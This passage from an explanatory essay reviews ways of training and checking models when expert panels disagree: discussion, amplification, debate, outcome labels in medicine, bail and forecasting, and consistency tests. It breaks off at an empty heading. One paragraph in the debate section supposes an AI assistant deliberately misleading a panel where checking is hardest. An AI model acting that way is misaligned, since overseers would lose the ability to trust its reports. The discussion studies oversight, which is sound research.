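The workers also said why they thought they had disagreed. Groups that blamed a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste were less likely to reach agreement, which is desirable when a case is ambiguous. Discussion can only spread knowledge that at least one member already has, and when groups said a case needed more expertise, those that agreed were more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

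A lasting split can therefore be useful for training. The label can be the consensus where discussion produced one, and the vote shares that remain where it did not. The experts' reasons may be worth keeping too. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), a small study of ten non-specialist eye-care professionals, reports that reading the experts' discussions helped participants understand the correct diagnosis better than only learning which of their labels were wrong. A model may or may not benefit in the same way.

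### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) directly tested the combination of many quick and few careful judgments. Volunteers gave probabilities as answers to two kinds of question. Fermi questions asked whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Politifact questions asked whether a politician's statement was true, and volunteers could search the web to answer them.

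On each Fermi question, people gave a fast answer within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes for a slow answer. For Politifact the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The program had to predict each person's slow answer. To simulate a tight budget, the researchers hid most of the slow answers in the training data, leaving only about 3% in the hardest version. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions.

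| Prediction | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, about 3% | Politifact, all slow answers | Politifact, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| The true answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

These results are disappointing. The neural network was barely better than always predicting 50%, and no better on the Fermi questions with few slow answers. With all the slow answers, the regression reduced the error by 29% on Fermi questions but by only 10% on Politifact. With about 3% of them, it reduced the error by 17% and 7% respectively. The regression also ignored the text of the question and relied on other people's answers to it, so it could not have predicted anything about a new question.

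Evans and colleagues mostly blame their data. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than they had expected, so a model could learn little about the effect of thinking longer. They could not rule out that the best two thirds of the volunteers were all equally skilled. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the language models of the time also could not learn which ones people would find hard. Current language models have far more knowledge of such questions before training starts, which may have reduced the last problem but does not solve the first two.

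Careful verdicts can still be far from the truth, as the last row of the table shows. A program that gave every right answer with certainty did much worse at predicting these verdicts than one that always predicted 50%, because people often remain unsure even after several minutes. A model trained to predict slow judgments must therefore reproduce the experts' remaining doubts and mistakes.

### Panels with AI assistants

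More time and discussion can improve experts' judgments only up to a point, and a model may eventually surpass even their most careful ones. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh describes two responses to this problem. Researchers can strengthen the supervision until it is better than the model, or they can rely on weak-to-strong generalization. Ansh argues that they should treat the two approaches as one line of work and combine them freely.

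Amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, takes the first approach. A person $H$ divides a hard question into easier ones, has copies of a model $W$ answer them, and combines the answers. Ansh calls the combined system $\text{Amp}(H,W)$ and suggests training a stronger model $S$ to imitate it. For a borderline breast lesion, the pathologist might ask one copy to measure the abnormal area, another to count the duct spaces involved, and a third to find similar published cases. $S$ would then learn to give her final verdict directly from the slide.

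Training the new model to reproduce the combined system's answers is called distillation. The new model can then serve as the assistant in the next round, so the system being imitated keeps improving. The project page *Predicting Slow Judgments*, from Ought, a research organisation that worked with Evans, compares the first round of distillation to predicting slow human judgments. The disappointing experiment was partly meant as practice for distillation.

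Amplification works only if the question can be divided, and much of an expert's skill may lie in judgments that she can't break into steps. Small errors also add up, so if a verdict depends on five answers that are each right 95% of the time, independently, all five are right only 77% of the time. The assistants can correct a misread measurement, but if the pathologist combines their answers using a mistaken rule, she will apply that rule more accurately than before. Ansh suggests adding random errors to the labels, hoping that $S$ will learn something more robust than a simulation of $\text{Amp}(H,W)$, but random errors would not hide a consistent mistake.

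In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debates to improve a weak supervisor's labels. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter language model argued for three turns about whether an answer was correct. The researchers then trained four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on true labels, giving each copy transcripts from a different set of debates. They labeled new cases with the average of the four models' predictions and trained the 14-billion-parameter student on those labels.

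| Task | Small model without debate | Student, plain labels | Student, labels made with debates | Ceiling | PGR, plain / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44 / 0.76 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51 / 0.69 |
| Common-sense reading | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30 / 0.57 |
| Preferred chatbot reply | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35 / 0.70 |

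Debate raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, but the rise in PGR looks large because the gap between the small model and the ceiling is only two to four points. On the chatbot replies, even the ceiling is close to chance, so a PGR of 0.70 is not meaningful there. PGR also compares the student with a small model that had no debates to read, so it doesn't measure whether the student surpassed the improved supervisor that trained it.

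Debate has a more basic weakness: each side tries to win. An alternative, borrowed from human mediation, has the models work together. They identify exactly where they disagree, examine the evidence for the conflicting claims, and then either agree or name the point that everything else depends on. In a 2026 test, non-expert language models judging questions were right 62.1% of the time with this help, compared with 49.2% with standard debate. As training labels, the verdicts reached with this help would be about as reliable as the majority in the invented panel's 3–2 votes.

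### Whether the careful verdict deserves to be the target

The most familiar danger of discussion is conformity. When Schaekermann and colleagues first had sleep technologists meet in person, the most dominant members and those seen as most expert swayed the group. The effect on training depends on who gives way. In the table, the invented panel's discussion corrects every slip that at least one expert avoided, except in the first row, where the vote stands.

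| Outcome of discussing a misleading case | Labels right, of 900 | Model's most probable answers right, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, the vote stands | 692 | 700 |
| The majority prevails | 732 | 700 |
| One expert who is right persuades the others | 866 | 900 |

If the majority prevails, the labels improve but the trained model does not, because it had already learned to ignore the slips. Its answers on the 200 misleading cases will change only if the experts who are right win about 60% of the splits there. They need more than half because the panel is unanimously wrong on 34 of the 200 and has nothing to discuss in those cases.

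The best defence against conformity is to change how the discussion is run. After the in-person sessions, the sleep researchers hid the experts' identities and had them write instead of speak. In the crowd experiment, workers gave their final answers individually and could declare a case irresolvable. About half of the groups that started with two against one ended with the majority's answer, while the others stayed divided or moved to the dissenter's side. The researchers take this as evidence against groupthink. It does show that many dissenters held out. Dissenters may still have given in too often, though a majority can also win because it is right.

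A second difficulty is that "what the experts would say" depends on which experts are asked, when, on what evidence and under what rules. Krause and colleagues' specialists found the official grades too vague for some photographs and agreed on more precise definitions, which were stricter than those used in everyday practice. The adjudicated photographs used for tuning and those used for testing were even graded under different rules for signs of swelling in the centre of the retina. In one set, certain deposits counted if they were within two disc diameters of the centre (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head), and in the other only if they were within one. The same eye could therefore get different labels in the two sets, even though both had a full consensus.

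Ordinary labels depend on similar choices, which usually go unrecorded, so recording them is already an improvement. One can also have several independent panels discuss the same case, as the crowd researchers did with up to 16 groups. If nine out of ten panels agree, the verdict does not depend much on who took part. If the panels divide evenly, the share reaching each verdict can serve as a soft label, as the shares of individual votes did. Repeating the discussion shows how stable the verdict is, but panels from one profession may all share a misconception.

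A model that predicts the outcome of discussions may also learn what persuades experts. In an example from Lang, Huang and Li, one debater correctly says that electromagnets lift scrap iron, and the other falsely replies that their magnetic field is too weak. The honest debater's next reply, which the paper presents as a convincing refutation, only repeats that electromagnets lift magnetic materials and doesn't address the field's strength. A judge who did not already know the answer would have little reason to believe one side over the other, although supporters of debate argue that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

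The small models in that experiment could learn from true labels which arguments to trust. A panel can't be trained this way without known answers, and an assistant that wanted to mislead the panel could do so where checking is hardest. Ansh proposes testing the whole procedure against models that other researchers have built to undermine it. According to the post, such tests probably couldn't give much confidence in weak-to-strong methods, so they are more a way to discover the problem than to solve it.

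Some errors survive discussion because the panel lacks the evidence to correct them. Krause and colleagues' specialists judged swelling of the retina from visible deposits, but diagnosing it properly usually requires stereoscopic photographs or a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Three specialists can therefore agree about the deposits and still be wrong about the swelling. The remedy is to give the panel the scan for a sample of patients while the model still receives only the photograph. The model then learns which signs in the photograph predict what experts would conclude from the scan, and these may include signs the experts never used. This works for facts that someone can obtain now, but other facts become known only through later events.

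Adjudication usually skips unanimous cases. Even if the panel discusses a sample of them, five experts who share a misconception will agree again unless an outsider joins them or someone supplies a fact that none of them had.

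## Training on outcomes the experts could not see

An outcome label comes from a decisive test or a later event rather than from the experts' verdicts, so it can supply a fact that no panel member had. For example, a model that classifies skin photographs can train on biopsy results, and a model that forecasts events from the news can train on which events took place.

The loss stays the same, but the model now learns how often each outcome $z$ follows cases like $x$:

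$$m(y|x)=P(z=y\mid x)$$

The model can therefore use signs that every expert misses.

On the invented panel, a model trained on vote shares gives the right answer only a 30% probability on the 200 misleading cases. If a decisive test reveals the right answer for each training case, that probability rises to 100%, and a model that can recognise the misleading cases is right on all 900 answerable cases instead of 700. Outcomes can work even if they point to the right answer only 70% of the time, because some dangerous lesions never progress and some harmless-looking ones do. With 20 misleading cases in the training data, there is a 95% chance that most of their outcomes will point to the right answer, whereas adding more votes would only strengthen the misconception.

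The test has to resolve the question the experts disagree on. A biopsy can do that when radiologists disagree about an X-ray, but pathologists who disagree about whether a lesion is ADH or DCIS are already looking at the biopsy. Only later events could show which of these lesions were dangerous.

### Knee pain instead of radiologists' grades

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on a scale that dates back decades and was developed in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade misses something inside the knee. Emma Pierson, Mullainathan and three others trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays, in a study that Mullainathan (2021) summarises in slides.

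They used 25,049 observations of single knees from 2,877 patients for training and development, and 11,320 from another 1,295 patients for testing. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average. The table shows how much of the differences in pain each measure of severity explains.

| | Radiologists' grade | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain among all patients | 10% | 16% |
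| Gap between Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Gap by income | 16% | 32% |
| Gap by education | 8% | 30% |

When the researchers used both measures to predict pain, the radiologists' grade did not detectably improve the prediction. Much of the racial gap therefore seems to reflect something visible in the knee that the grade leaves out.

The experts did not disappear from training entirely. The network also learned to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, with a loss of the form

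$$(Y-\hat Y)^2+\lambda\sum_j(C_j-\hat C_j)^2$$

where $Y$ is the pain score, $C_j$ is a radiologist's reading of feature $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of these readings. The readings helped the network learn what to look for, while the pain score determined its final answer. This is a sensible way to use experts when outcomes are scarce. Slides on the study from the National Academies point out that every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but that X-rays paired with patients' pain are much harder to find.

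The makeup of the training sample also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on diverse samples of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The radiologists were grading visible damage, not trying to predict pain, so the network did not simply beat them at the same task. The network also left most of the variation in pain unexplained, and the researchers could not tell which features it used. If surgeons used its predictions instead of the radiologists' grades, the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%, but the study did not test whether those patients would benefit.

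### Bail judges and the defendants they released

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York judges with two models. One predicted the judges' decisions, and the other predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court, which the researchers call "crime" for short.

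The model trained to imitate the judges outperformed them, much as Goldberg's formulas outperformed his psychologists. The model trained on outcomes did better still. In one simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Imitating the judges could remove their inconsistency, but correcting their consistent errors about risk required training on outcomes.

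These simulations face a problem called selective labels, which arises when experts' decisions determine whose outcomes anyone sees. For example, a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date. A judge may also have noticed something the data do not record, so jailed defendants could be riskier than released ones whose records look the same.

The same thing happens in medicine. Suppose a group of lesions look alike on a scan, but a fifth of them come with a lump the doctor can feel. Half of the lesions with a lump are malignant, compared with 5% of the rest. If doctors biopsy only the lesions with a lump, a model trained on scans and biopsy results will predict a 50% risk for every lesion in the group, although the average risk is $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.05=14\%$.

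Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking questions they could answer without the missing outcomes. They looked at the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges were therefore releasing many people who turned out to be very risky, whatever they knew about the defendants they jailed.

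A second method, called contraction, relies on judges who receive similar cases but differ in leniency. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the program starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. The method then compares the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Evaluating the program's choices requires outcomes only for people the lenient judge released. By this comparison, strict judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing 48% as many additional people, or a 76% larger reduction by jailing the same number.

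The full simulations still rely on assumptions about jailed defendants, such as that they would have behaved like similar people who were released. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data using economist Ashesh Rambachan's method, which allows for judges' private information and differing priorities. The method tests whether accurate predictions could explain a judge's decisions. For at least 32% of the judges, they could not, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The other judges may have made mistakes that the test cannot detect.

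Selective labels can also keep a panel's misconception from being corrected. Suppose the experts on the invented panel tend to mistake 200 dangerous lesions for harmless ones, and doctors test only the lesions that the majority calls dangerous. They would test about 33 of the 200, and every result would contradict the misconception, so a model that recognises this kind of lesion could still learn the truth. But if every expert held the misconception, doctors would test none of these lesions, and no outcome could correct it. Testing a small random sample regardless of the verdict would solve this problem. In the first case, a 5% sample of the 167 untested lesions would add about eight.

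### Resolved questions and the forecasting crowd

Questions about future events provide many outcome labels. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The price combines the traders' opinions and serves as the panel's verdict.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, the model read headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability $p$. Its reward was the negative Brier score, which is the squared difference between $p$ and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. If the true probability is $q$, the average reward is

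$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2=-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

The first part is highest when $p=q$, so honest probabilities get the highest reward. The second part is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions, where lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
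| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The model was also trained on 100,000 machine-written questions. It beat o1, a much larger model, but closed only about two fifths of its original gap to the crowd. In a simulation, small bets based on its forecasts made a profit. This suggests that the forecasts contained some information the prices lacked, although the prices were more accurate overall.

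*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) ranks pairs of a model's own forecasts by how close they came to the outcome and trains the model to prefer the closer one. Control models trained on randomised rankings did worse, so the improvement came from the outcomes and not just from extra practice with the questions.

In a newer study, *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to search for its own evidence. They trained it on more than 2,100 resolved questions and report a Brier score of 0.254, at about 5% of the cost of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. A difference of 0.002 on 265 test questions means little. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 on the usual definition, so neither model seems to have done well.

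Other AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters. In February 2026, the forecasting tournament site Metaculus (2026) said that humans were still ahead and that AI might pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems on a par with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its own questions. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing companies, cautions that parity here means a difference too small to detect, and that tournaments are not strict head-to-head tests.

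These wins are only indirect evidence for training on outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that such systems are usually general models like ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides their research. Their developers use outcomes when they rerun a system on past questions to see which instructions would have worked better. But this doesn't necessarily change the model's weights, and nobody has shown how much it contributes to the systems' success.

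### Noise in single events

If an event with a 60% chance happens, a forecast of 100% gets a better reward than the correct forecast of 60%. This advantage averages out over many questions, but some training methods prevent that.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the model answer each question several times. It rewards each answer by how far its score is above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model gives two forecasts, 90% and 99%. The 99% forecast scores 0.01 higher than the other if the event happens and 0.17 lower if it does not, so on average it scores lower by $0.1\times0.17-0.9\times0.01\approx0.008$. After the division, however, the higher-scoring forecast always gets $+1$ and the other $-1$. The 99% forecast scores higher nine times in ten, so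 its average reward is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, and training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used a simulation to measure how noisy outcomes affect training. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as the probability of a "yes". A small model trained on the exact answers got about 75% of them right. When trained only on a yes or no drawn at random with that probability, it got about 65% right after 512 examples. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers got 67.5%, so the model trained on random outcomes had learned nothing useful from them. On real resolved questions,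 Levy's models learned to answer 50% every time.

These results probably make outcome training look worse than it is. Levy later wrote that he had not known about the problem with GRPO's division and that this problem weakens his outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues removed the division, used many more questions, and did get an improvement.

Levy's remedy was to train on market prices instead. The cross-entropy of his smallest model's forecasts against those prices fell from 1.66 to 0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62. But the training target then includes the crowd's mistakes, and a score measured against market prices could not show that a model had surpassed the market.

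Xu (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, but the market always prices it at 60%. The price has a squared error of 0.01, however many questions there are. The average of $n$ outcomes has an expected squared error of $0.21/n$, so outcomes are the better target only when there are more than 21 similar questions.

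### Proxies and delays

An outcome label corrects the panel only if the recorded outcome is the one that matters. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might train a model to predict their health-care costs, because costs are easy to record. But Mullainathan points out that Black patients in the United States use less care than equally ill white patients, so a model that accurately predicts use will underestimate how sick Black patients are. If two equally sick patients cost \$10,000 and \$7,000 a year, a perfect cost model will rank the second as healthier. More data will not help, because the model already predicts cost correctly. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* contrasts this failure with the knee study, whose researchers chose their target to reduce a disparity.

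The remedy is to measure something closer to the goal, such as illness itself, or to compare several outcomes. Judges might have been giving up accuracy on missed court dates to prevent something worse, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked other kinds of crime, including violent crime, and found that their gains held there too.

When outcomes take a long time to arrive, it is tempting to train on early signs instead. Archived cases also avoid the wait because their outcomes are already known, but the model must not see anything from after the date of its prediction. Turtel and colleagues tested only on questions asked after the last training question had resolved, and removed those whose news summaries revealed later events. They also trained on each question only once, because a second pass would have let the model memorise what happened.

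Archives can have selective labels too. A question such as "Will this minister resign by December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a collection of questions that have already resolved contains too many yeses. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they collected the data.

Borderline breast lesions combine most of these difficulties. An invasive cancer may take ten years to appear, and surgeons remove lesions called DCIS, so nobody learns which would have stayed harmless. A cancer that appears later may also have started somewhere else in the breast. A trial that randomly assigned some women with low-risk lesions to monitoring would provide the missing outcomes, but only for lesions doctors considered safe enough to leave alone.

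### Questions that no outcome can settle

Some factual questions have outcomes that nobody can observe. If a patient has surgery, nobody sees what would have happened without it. A randomised trial can show the average effect of surgery, but not the effect on that patient. Forecasts about what would follow from a decision have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

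Other questions require value judgments, which outcomes cannot settle. A model can learn from outcomes that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing a court date, but no court record can show whether 20% justifies jail. Follow-up can show how many cancers a stricter definition of DCIS would miss, but not how many unnecessary operations are worth accepting to avoid missing one cancer.

When a higher court overturns a ruling, the appeal judges are acting as another panel, so their decision is adjudication rather than an outcome. Sales and prizes do not settle whether a novel is good, since they depend on advertising, fashion and other people's opinions.

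Replacing such a judgment with a factual label can change the answer. *Judging facts, judging norms* finds that people label the same item differently depending on whether they are asked if it has a certain feature or if it breaks a rule about that feature. A model trained on the factual labels therefore makes different decisions from one trained on the labels about rule-breaking. For bail, this is a reason to train on outcomes to estimate the risk, and to leave people to decide how much risk justifies jail.

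## Checking a model that contradicts the panel

When no biopsy or later event can settle a question, evaluators usually score a model against the panel's majority. This marks the model wrong every time it corrects the majority. A model that is always right therefore scores only 76.9% on the invented panel's 900 answerable cases, while one that has learned the common misconception scores 91.9%.

Such a score leaves a model's true accuracy wide open. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give the example of an answer key that is right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier scores 90% against it. So does a classifier that copies every mistake in the key and adds as many of its own, though it is right only 80% of the time. With two possible answers, if the key has accuracy $a$ and the model scores $s$ against it, the model's true accuracy can lie anywhere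 between

$$|a+s-1|\quad\text{and}\quad 1-|a-s|$$

For $a=s=76.9\%$, the range is 53.8% to 100%, and the value within it depends on how far the model's mistakes overlap with the key's. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that an imperfect reference can likewise make a medical test look better or worse than it is.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, try to get around this with two bounds that need no true labels. With $K$ experts, and $\ell_i$ for expert $i$'s label, the average expert's accuracy is at most

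$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^K\sum_{j=1}^K P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}$$

because two experts who are both right must agree. This assumes that one expert's being right makes another no less likely to be right. The model's accuracy, in turn, is at least its agreement with the majority, provided that where the majority is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the second bound exceeds the first, the model beats the average expert. On this basis, Xu and his co-authors conclude that some models for sentiment and sentence-pair tasks already do.

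On the invented panel, the test fails the perfect model, which scores 76.9%, and passes the model with the misconception, which scores 91.9%. The first bound is 85.2%, because two experts agree on 65.8% of the answerable cases. The theorem does not apply to the second model, because when the majority is wrong, this model makes the same mistake four times out of five. It is more accurate than the average expert here, by 77.8% to 68.9%. But if the misconception affected half of all cases, the model would still pass with an accuracy of 50%, below the average expert's 55%.

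### One held-out expert

Evaluators can instead hold out one expert and score everyone else against that person's verdicts. Resnick and colleagues recommend repeating this for each expert and averaging the scores. The table shows the expected results for the invented panel.

| | True accuracy | Score against the five-vote majority | Score against one held-out expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert from outside the panel | 68.9% | 73.6% | 65.8% |
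| Program that counts the panel's five votes | 76.9% | 100% | 73.6% |
| Model with the misconception | 77.8% | 91.9% | 77.8% |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 76.9% | 68.9% |

Scoring against a held-out expert removes the vote-counting program's unfair advantage, because the program no longer helps write the answer key. But the perfect model still scores lower than the model with the misconception, because the held-out expert probably shares that misconception.

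Resnick and colleagues also define a model's rater equivalence, the smallest number of experts whose combined verdict scores as well as the model does. With majority votes and random tie-breaks, the perfect model has a rater equivalence of 2.6, which means using three experts on 60% of cases and two on the rest. No finite number of experts scores as well as the model with the misconception.

They recommend this kind of scoring mainly where differing verdicts are all legitimate, or where missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught is worse than missing one that 60% would have. If every case has one right answer and every mistake does equal harm, they find no theoretical justification for any panel size. Larger panels often help, though. In one simulation, the experts missed 20% of positive cases and misjudged 30% of negative ones. A classifier that was right 99% of the time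 scored 74% against one expert and 88% against a majority of five. But the researchers constructed a case in which a single expert ranks two classifiers correctly and a majority of three reverses the order, by a very small margin.

### Answers that arrive later

The most direct check is to withhold some cases from training and wait for their outcomes. Only the cases on which the model and the panel's majority disagree are needed to tell which is more accurate. In a random sample of 30 of the invented panel's answerable cases, a perfect model would disagree with the majority on about seven. If the model and the majority were equally likely to be right in each disagreement, the model would be right in all seven less than 1% of the time. If the model were right in only 60% of disagreements, a reliable result would require about 190 of them.

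Checking only the cases on which the model and the panel disagree gives a misleading picture of how accurate either is. The model with the misconception disagrees with the panel's majority on about 73 cases. Checking these would correctly show that the model is right on eight more of them than the majority. But if every case on which they agree counts as right, the model's accuracy appears to be 96% instead of 77.8%, because nobody has checked the 167 cases that both get wrong. Medical researchers call a similar procedure discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a reliable reference, says that it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. Checking a random sample of the agreed cases as well would reveal the problem.

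The cases with known answers may be the easy ones. A perfect model would contradict the invented panel in 208 cases, of which 97 had 3–2 votes, 77 had 4–1 votes and 34 were unanimous. A test set of only unanimous cases would therefore exclude five sixths of the model's corrections, and a test set of only split votes would exclude the other sixth. Testers can avoid this by drawing cases from every vote pattern and weighting the results by how common each pattern is.

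### Blind review of the conflicts

If no outcome is available, experts outside the panel can compare the model's answer and reasons with the panel's, without knowing which is which. In *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, physicians in Lima chose antibiotics for urinary tract infections and agreed with OneChoice's main recommendation about half the time. When they differed, a blinded outside panel usually preferred OneChoice's choice. The researchers do not claim that OneChoice is clinically superior overall, and they call for studies that include patients' outcomes.

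Reviewers can also judge a random selection of cases, as in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*. Ten clinicians each read the records of 80 patient visits. Each record came with a list of diagnoses and orders, either from one of two models or from the decisions made at the visit. Without knowing the source, the clinicians marked every item they disagreed with and everything they thought was missing. This design can catch mistakes that the model shares with the original doctors, unless the reviewers share them too.

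Reviewers with the same training as the panel are a weak check on a common misconception. If five new experts voted on the 208 cases where a perfect model contradicts the invented panel, the majority would side with the model in less than a third of them. They would side with it in most of them only if the model's reasons persuaded the experts on about 39% of the misleading cases. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, two blinded medical oncologists rated treatment recommendations from ChatGPT-5 and from a hospital's multispecialty tumour board. A preference common among medical oncologists could have influenced both doctors' ratings.

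Reviewers may also accept a persuasive answer that is wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* counted such cases using images with known diagnoses. Clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from the images, then saw a model's recommendation and could change their minds. They accepted it in 395 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own diagnosis, and 16 of the diagnoses they accepted were wrong. Without the known diagnoses, those 16 could not have been distinguished from the other 379. The model was still clearly useful, since across all 1,300 assessments, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong.

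### Tests of logical consistency

Some mistakes are detectable without either outcomes or reviewers. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the test cannot show which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for violations of rules of the form

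$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\;\Rightarrow\;Q\big(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots\big)$$

where $P$ is a relation between the inputs, and $Q$ is a relation that must then hold between the model's answers $f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots$

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" first tests Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning, but it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered the chance to 0% once Black had made that move. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

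For forecasting, the researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2. The last column gives the results when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
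| Records and running totals move only one way | 42.0% | 16.0% | – |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction helped with the rule it was meant for, but not with the others.

In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 defendants should get bail. In 78 cases, it denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact it weighted most reversed half of its findings of no violation.

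A model can pass such tests and still be wrong. A follow-up paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), points out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of them. A model that applied the same wrong size limit to every breast lesion would also pass several.

More consistent models tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a model's probabilities. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, but 81.7% to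 the combined range. Buying bets on the two separate ranges and selling one on the combined range makes money whatever the stock does. Across 15 models, the rankings by consistency and by accuracy correlated at 0.91.

Part of this correlation probably arises because stronger models do better on both measures. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, accuracy did not reliably improve. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model without special training removed every violation measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. The paper's trained model improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced violations by 82% to 90%. Its training used actual outcomes as well as consistency rules, so this is not evidence that consistency alone improves accuracy.

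### What recent medical comparisons measure

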